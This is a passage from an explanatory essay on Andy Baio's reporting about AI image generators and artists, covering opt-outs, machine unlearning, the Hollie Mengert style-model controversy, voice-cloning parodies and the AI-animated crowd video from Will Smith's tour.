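But even for a well-informed artist on a site like that, a robots.txt file or a "noai" tag covers only a web page, not copies of the picture elsewhere. If a fan reposts a drawing to Pinterest, the largest single source in Baio's index, the new page doesn't carry the artist's instructions. A useful opt-out would require the developer to recognize the picture itself wherever it appeared.

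Blocking crawlers can also do harm. That May, Baio (2026) linked to a report that more than 340 local news outlets were blocking the Internet Archive because they feared AI companies might train on its copies of their work. The Archive preserves web pages that would otherwise disappear.

Baio doesn't seem to have said publicly what he thinks of Have I Been Trained, DeviantArt's reversal or the later tools. When he shared his November 2022 post on Mastodon, a reader asked how an artist could opt out of this kind of fine-tuning, and he doesn't appear to have answered.

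### Can a trained model forget?

Baio doubted that a model can forget what it has learned. The opt-out he asked for didn't require that, because it covered only future training. According to MIT Technology Review, the opt-outs that Stability and OpenAI offered also covered only future training. Someone whose pictures helped train the first Stable Diffusion could keep them out of a later version, but the first version would not change.

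A developer can remove an artist's influence by retraining a model from scratch without their pictures. Mostaque, Stability's founder, said training the original model cost about $600,000, so no company will retrain every time someone objects. It could collect the requests and apply them to its next model, which is effectively how an opt-out from future training works.

Machine unlearning is a cheaper alternative, in which developers adjust a finished model to suppress something it has learned. In 2023 researchers at Northeastern University and MIT fine-tuned Stable Diffusion so that naming an artist in a prompt steered the model away from that artist's style. Later that year, a group at New York University tested this method and several others, and for every one they found new inputs, in effect made-up words, that brought the erased material back. The models could still produce the style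 but no longer connected it to the artist's name. In 2024 another team found that fine-tuning a model on unrelated pictures could also bring back erased material.

These results mostly support Baio. Suppressing a name still has some value, since most users will type the name and give up if it doesn't work. But it doesn't remove what the model learned, and anyone who downloaded an openly released model like Stable Diffusion before the change can keep using that copy.

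Artists have had more success with small models fine-tuned on one person's work, because a developer can take down the whole model. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, told Veltman that several artists had asked for such removals. Developers don't have to comply, but Jernite said they usually do.

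## What does Baio think image generators do to creators?

In August 2022 Baio thought image generators might bring "a massive democratization in the creation of art", or they might make artists' precarious lives harder and give harassers a new tool. He didn't claim to know which, but he thought the good outcome "won't happen on its own". He was more definite about paid work, writing that demand for some of it, from stock photography to commissioned illustration, would probably fall as the models improved.

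He wrote this after a month of making pictures with DALL·E 2, and said he had never felt so conflicted about a new technology. He was already uneasy about NightCafe, a commercial service that suggested living artists' names for customers to add to their prompts. One of those artists, Simon Stålenhag, had publicly objected to the practice.

### Has demand for artists' work fallen?

The evidence so far supports both the hope and the worry. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), the economists Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu analyzed more than a million job posts on a large freelancing site. After the main image generators came out, posts for graphic design and 3D modeling fell by about 17% compared with jobs that AI was less able to do. Their data ends in mid-2023, when the tools were much worse, so the effect could easily be larger now. But the study covers small jobs on one site, and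 its results may not apply well to illustrators who work for publishers and film studios.

In *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam studied the other market Baio had named, stock images. After a large online marketplace began to accept AI-generated pictures, more people sold pictures and customers bought more of them, which is roughly the democratization Baio hoped for. But the number of artists selling work made without AI fell.

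Baio later described how chatbots could also reduce creators' income. When Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, he complained on Mastodon that Google was "extracting all value out of the internet" and burying the pages it relied on like footnotes. He asked how long publishers and bloggers would keep producing free material for the company for little or nothing in return. Unlike an illustrator who loses a commission to a generated picture, a blogger loses readers because the chatbot has already answered their question.

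### Hollie Mengert becomes a model

Market studies offer little evidence of how image generators make a particular artist feel. Baio's best-known reporting on that is his November 2022 Waxy story about Hollie Mengert, a Los Angeles illustrator and character designer.

At first, Stable Diffusion could imitate only people and styles that appeared often in its training data. It drew a perfect Mickey Mouse but did poorly with Garfield and Danny DeVito, and it couldn't produce Baio's likeness at all. DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that Google researchers announced on August 26, 2022, removed this limit. The user supplies a few pictures (three to five can be enough) and a phrase to label them, and the software adjusts the model until the phrase reliably produces the person, object or style in the pictures. Google kept its code private because people might use it to mislead others. Eleven days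 later, an Amazon engineer released a version for Stable Diffusion that anyone could use. Until then, artists who weren't famous enough for the original model to have learned their style had been fairly safe from imitation.

In late October, friends and fans messaged Mengert to say that someone had made a model of her art style. A Reddit user called MysteryInc152 had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 of her illustrations and released the result under an open license. Training took about two and a half hours on a rented processor and cost less than $2. To get a picture in her style, users typed a description followed by "holliemengert artstyle".

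Mengert told Baio that it felt invasive to find her name on a tool she knew nothing about. She would have refused permission even for the pictures she had the right to license. She also thought the model imitated her work poorly. It could mimic brush textures and pick up some colors and shapes, but she called those "the most surface-level area of art". She took pride in authentic expressions and relatable characters, and she didn't think the model's images reflected the decisions she would make. She suspected that whoever made it had thought of her as a brand and hadn't considered that there was a person behind the style.

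Mengert disagreed with the most popular Reddit comment, whose writer assumed that thousands of people could now copy her work "almost exactly". She thought the model hadn't copied what gets an illustrator hired. Her view makes the case a weaker example of replacement than it first appears, but she may have been too optimistic, because some clients will accept a rough likeness if it costs almost nothing, and the tools have improved a lot since 2022. Her main complaint was that strangers could use her name to produce pictures she found unlike her own, and that she had no control over what they made. That complaint didn't depend on losing work, and poor imitations arguably make the problem worse.

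### Ogbogu Kalu's defense

MysteryInc152 was Ogbogu Kalu, a Nigerian mechanical engineering student in New Brunswick, Canada. He wanted to make a series of comic books, which would have taken him years even if he could draw and write well. Stable Diffusion was free and had useful editing tools, but he couldn't get a consistent comic book style out of it until he tried DreamBooth. He is a good example of the people Baio had in mind when he wrote about democratization.

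Kalu first learned of Mengert's work from another Reddit user, who was trying to fine-tune a model on her pictures and getting poor results. Kalu improved the set of images, ran the training himself and published the model the next day.

He told Baio he thought this was acceptable because nobody can copyright a style and he expected courts to find that training is fair use. He also argued that the model didn't store the pictures, since it was trained on over 100 terabytes of images but its file was about 4 gigabytes. He compared what it does to "trying to recall a vivid memory from your past". He added that the technology was coming anyway, as Adobe and Microsoft were already adding image generators to their design software.

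The file size argument is stronger for the original model than for Kalu's. Four gigabytes divided among 2.3 billion pictures is less than two bytes each, so the model can't hold copies of most of them. But fine-tuning repeatedly shows the model the same 32 pictures, which makes close copies more likely. The small file size is therefore little reassurance to Mengert, though this doesn't show that Kalu's model produced any close copies.

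Kalu had argued more harshly on Reddit that anyone who used Stable Diffusion was contributing to "the destruction of the current industry". He wrote that users who condemned him for training on one living artist were deceiving themselves about being the good guys, because he saw no functional difference between what they did and what he did.

Kalu's best point is that the original model also learned from artists who hadn't agreed to it, so it's awkward to enjoy that model and then object to his. But this only shows that the two practices might be equally wrong, and Baio, who had criticized both, could accept that. Kalu also overlooked a practical difference between them, since he could have asked Mengert for permission with one email.

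When Baio asked whether the artist should have any say anyway, Kalu paused for a few seconds, then said it depended. He said this case was different because "it directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them." He then returned to the legal argument and guessed that artists wouldn't really have a say if the use was transformative.

The next day Kalu asked how the conversation with Mengert had gone. Baio told him she wasn't happy, felt it was invasive and was worried about her name. Kalu replied "That's fair enough", and within two minutes he had renamed the model from hollie-mengert-artstyle to Illustration-Diffusion and added a line saying she wasn't affiliated with it. He left the model up, and because he had only renamed it, not retrained it, "holliemengert artstyle" presumably still worked as a prompt.

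Two days later, Kalu released another model, trained on 40 pictures by the comic book artist James Daly III. Baio ended the post there, without comment. In replies to Baio on Mastodon, one reader wrote that Kalu could "have just... not", and another concluded that Kalu thought the name was the only legitimate objection. That's a reasonable guess from what Kalu did. He responded quickly to a complaint about labeling, which was easy to fix, but he doesn't seem to have treated her refusal as a reason to act differently next time.

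### Baio's own experiments

The day before he published Mengert's story, Baio used the same method on himself. He followed a YouTube tutorial, supplied 30 cropped photographs, and had a working model about 20 minutes later for $0.40. He used it to generate images of himself as a viking, a Greek statue, a muppet and Captain America. He said it was shocking how little effort this took and how immediately fun the results were.

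Unlike Mengert, Baio had agreed to be the subject. The experiment also made him more worried about people who would never agree. If a model of a person costs 40 cents, he wrote, people will make models of exes, co-workers and targets of online harassment, and some will combine them with models trained on pornography.

In October 2023 Baio tried voice cloning, this time with other people's voices. He imagined that "Weird Al" Yankovic, who is famous for comic versions of hit songs, had written the originals, and used cloned voices of the real stars to "cover" them. Willison (2023), in *2nd October 2023*, particularly enjoyed Madonna's "Like A Surgeon" and Lorde's "Foil". Dan (2023), in *Weird A.I. Yankovic*, quotes Baio's verdict: "This was a terrible idea and I regret everything." He seems to be joking, since he published the songs anyway.

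At least two of the singers, Michael Jackson and Kurt Cobain, were dead and couldn't have consented. People who cloned voices didn't usually ask permission, either. Baio reported on a Discord chat server where 500,000 members swapped tips on cloning celebrities. This was probably AI Hub, which Carnegie Mellon University researchers Lipton and Donahue studied that year. They noted that the artists typically have no involvement in such recordings. Discord removed AI Hub the same week. TorrentFreak's *Popular “AI Hub” Discord Taken Down Following Copyright Complaints* reports that the likely reason was members sharing copyrighted music, and that the legal status of the voice models was still undecided.

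Yankovic asks songwriters for permission before he parodies them, although he believes the law doesn't require it. He treats consent as a courtesy that artists owe each other. Baio seemed to want something similar from Kalu.

Baio's covers were still much milder than Kalu's model, because they were an obvious joke and nobody who might have hired Madonna would use "Like A Surgeon" instead. He had also defended similar parodies in Waxy's *With Questionable Copyright Claim, Jay-Z Orders Deepfake Audio Parodies off YouTube* (2020), even though Jay-Z's company objected to them. He appears to give an artist's refusal less weight when the result is a parody that doesn't compete with the artist. That distinction is sensible, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who, like Mengert, mainly objected to having her identity attached to things she didn't make.

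### Will Smith's real fans

By 2025 Baio was writing about another kind of harm, in which AI makes real people look fake. That August, a minute-long video from Will Smith's European tour spread widely because its crowd looked AI-generated. Faces were smeared, some people had too many fingers, and one sign seemed to read "From West Philly to West Swiggy". Most viewers decided that Smith's team had faked the crowd to hide poor ticket sales.

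Baio concluded that the crowds were real. Dan (2025), in *Will Smith’s concert crowds are real, but AI is blurring the lines*, quotes his explanation that two separate steps had distorted them. Smith's team used AI to turn professional photographs of the audience into short moving clips, and then YouTube processed the finished video, which made everything look much worse. Baio put the YouTube and Instagram versions side by side. The Instagram version was noticeably better throughout, though some of the audience clips still had problems.

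The evidence for this is good. PetaPixel's *Will Smith Used AI to Animate Concert Photos With Nightmarish Results* (2025) says that Baio found a normal-looking photo of the same crowd, which Smith had posted weeks earlier, and that Smith's UK dates had sold out, so he had little reason to fake an audience. It is less clear exactly what YouTube did. Boing Boing's *ai whether you ask for it or not just ask will smith* (2025) says that the company denied using generative AI or upscaling but admitted to "machine learning".

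Much of the mockery targeted a couple holding a sign that said one of Smith's songs had helped them survive cancer. Futurism called the image "nightmare fuel", and people on Reddit called it "pathetic" and "vile". Baio (2025) tracked down the couple, Patric and Géraldine from Bern, Switzerland, for *Interviewing the couple in the Will Smith AI crowd video*. Géraldine had loved Smith since watching *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air* as a child, and his song "You Can Make It" had given her hope during treatment. At the concert, Smith came down from the stage and hugged her.

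Baio wrote that the editing had "a dehumanizing effect" and had turned some of Smith's biggest fans into unreal versions of themselves. The couple were less bothered than he was. Patric said they hadn't noticed at first that AI had made the clip, and that they felt honored to appear in it. He found it crazy that people thought they didn't exist, but they were sad that some of the press wrote almost entirely about the AI. The software made the couple look strange, but journalists and commenters chose to ridicule them without finding out who they were. Baio warned the press to be careful about assuming what is fake.

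He also warned creators about using AI in their own work. He expected artists to use it for routine jobs such as making a horizontal video vertical or matching a performer's lips to a translation, and he thought Smith's team had probably seen animating a few photographs as convenient and harmless. The animation damaged Smith's reputation anyway, because people value a big crowd as proof of success. An executive at an image archive company told Veltman that crowd size is often a good indicator of how someone is doing. Once viewers know that software can generate a crowd, a performer with a real one has a reason not to alter the footage.

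Smith's team could have chosen not to animate the photographs. It had much less control over the second step, YouTube's processing, which Dan describes as a secret experiment on creators' videos.
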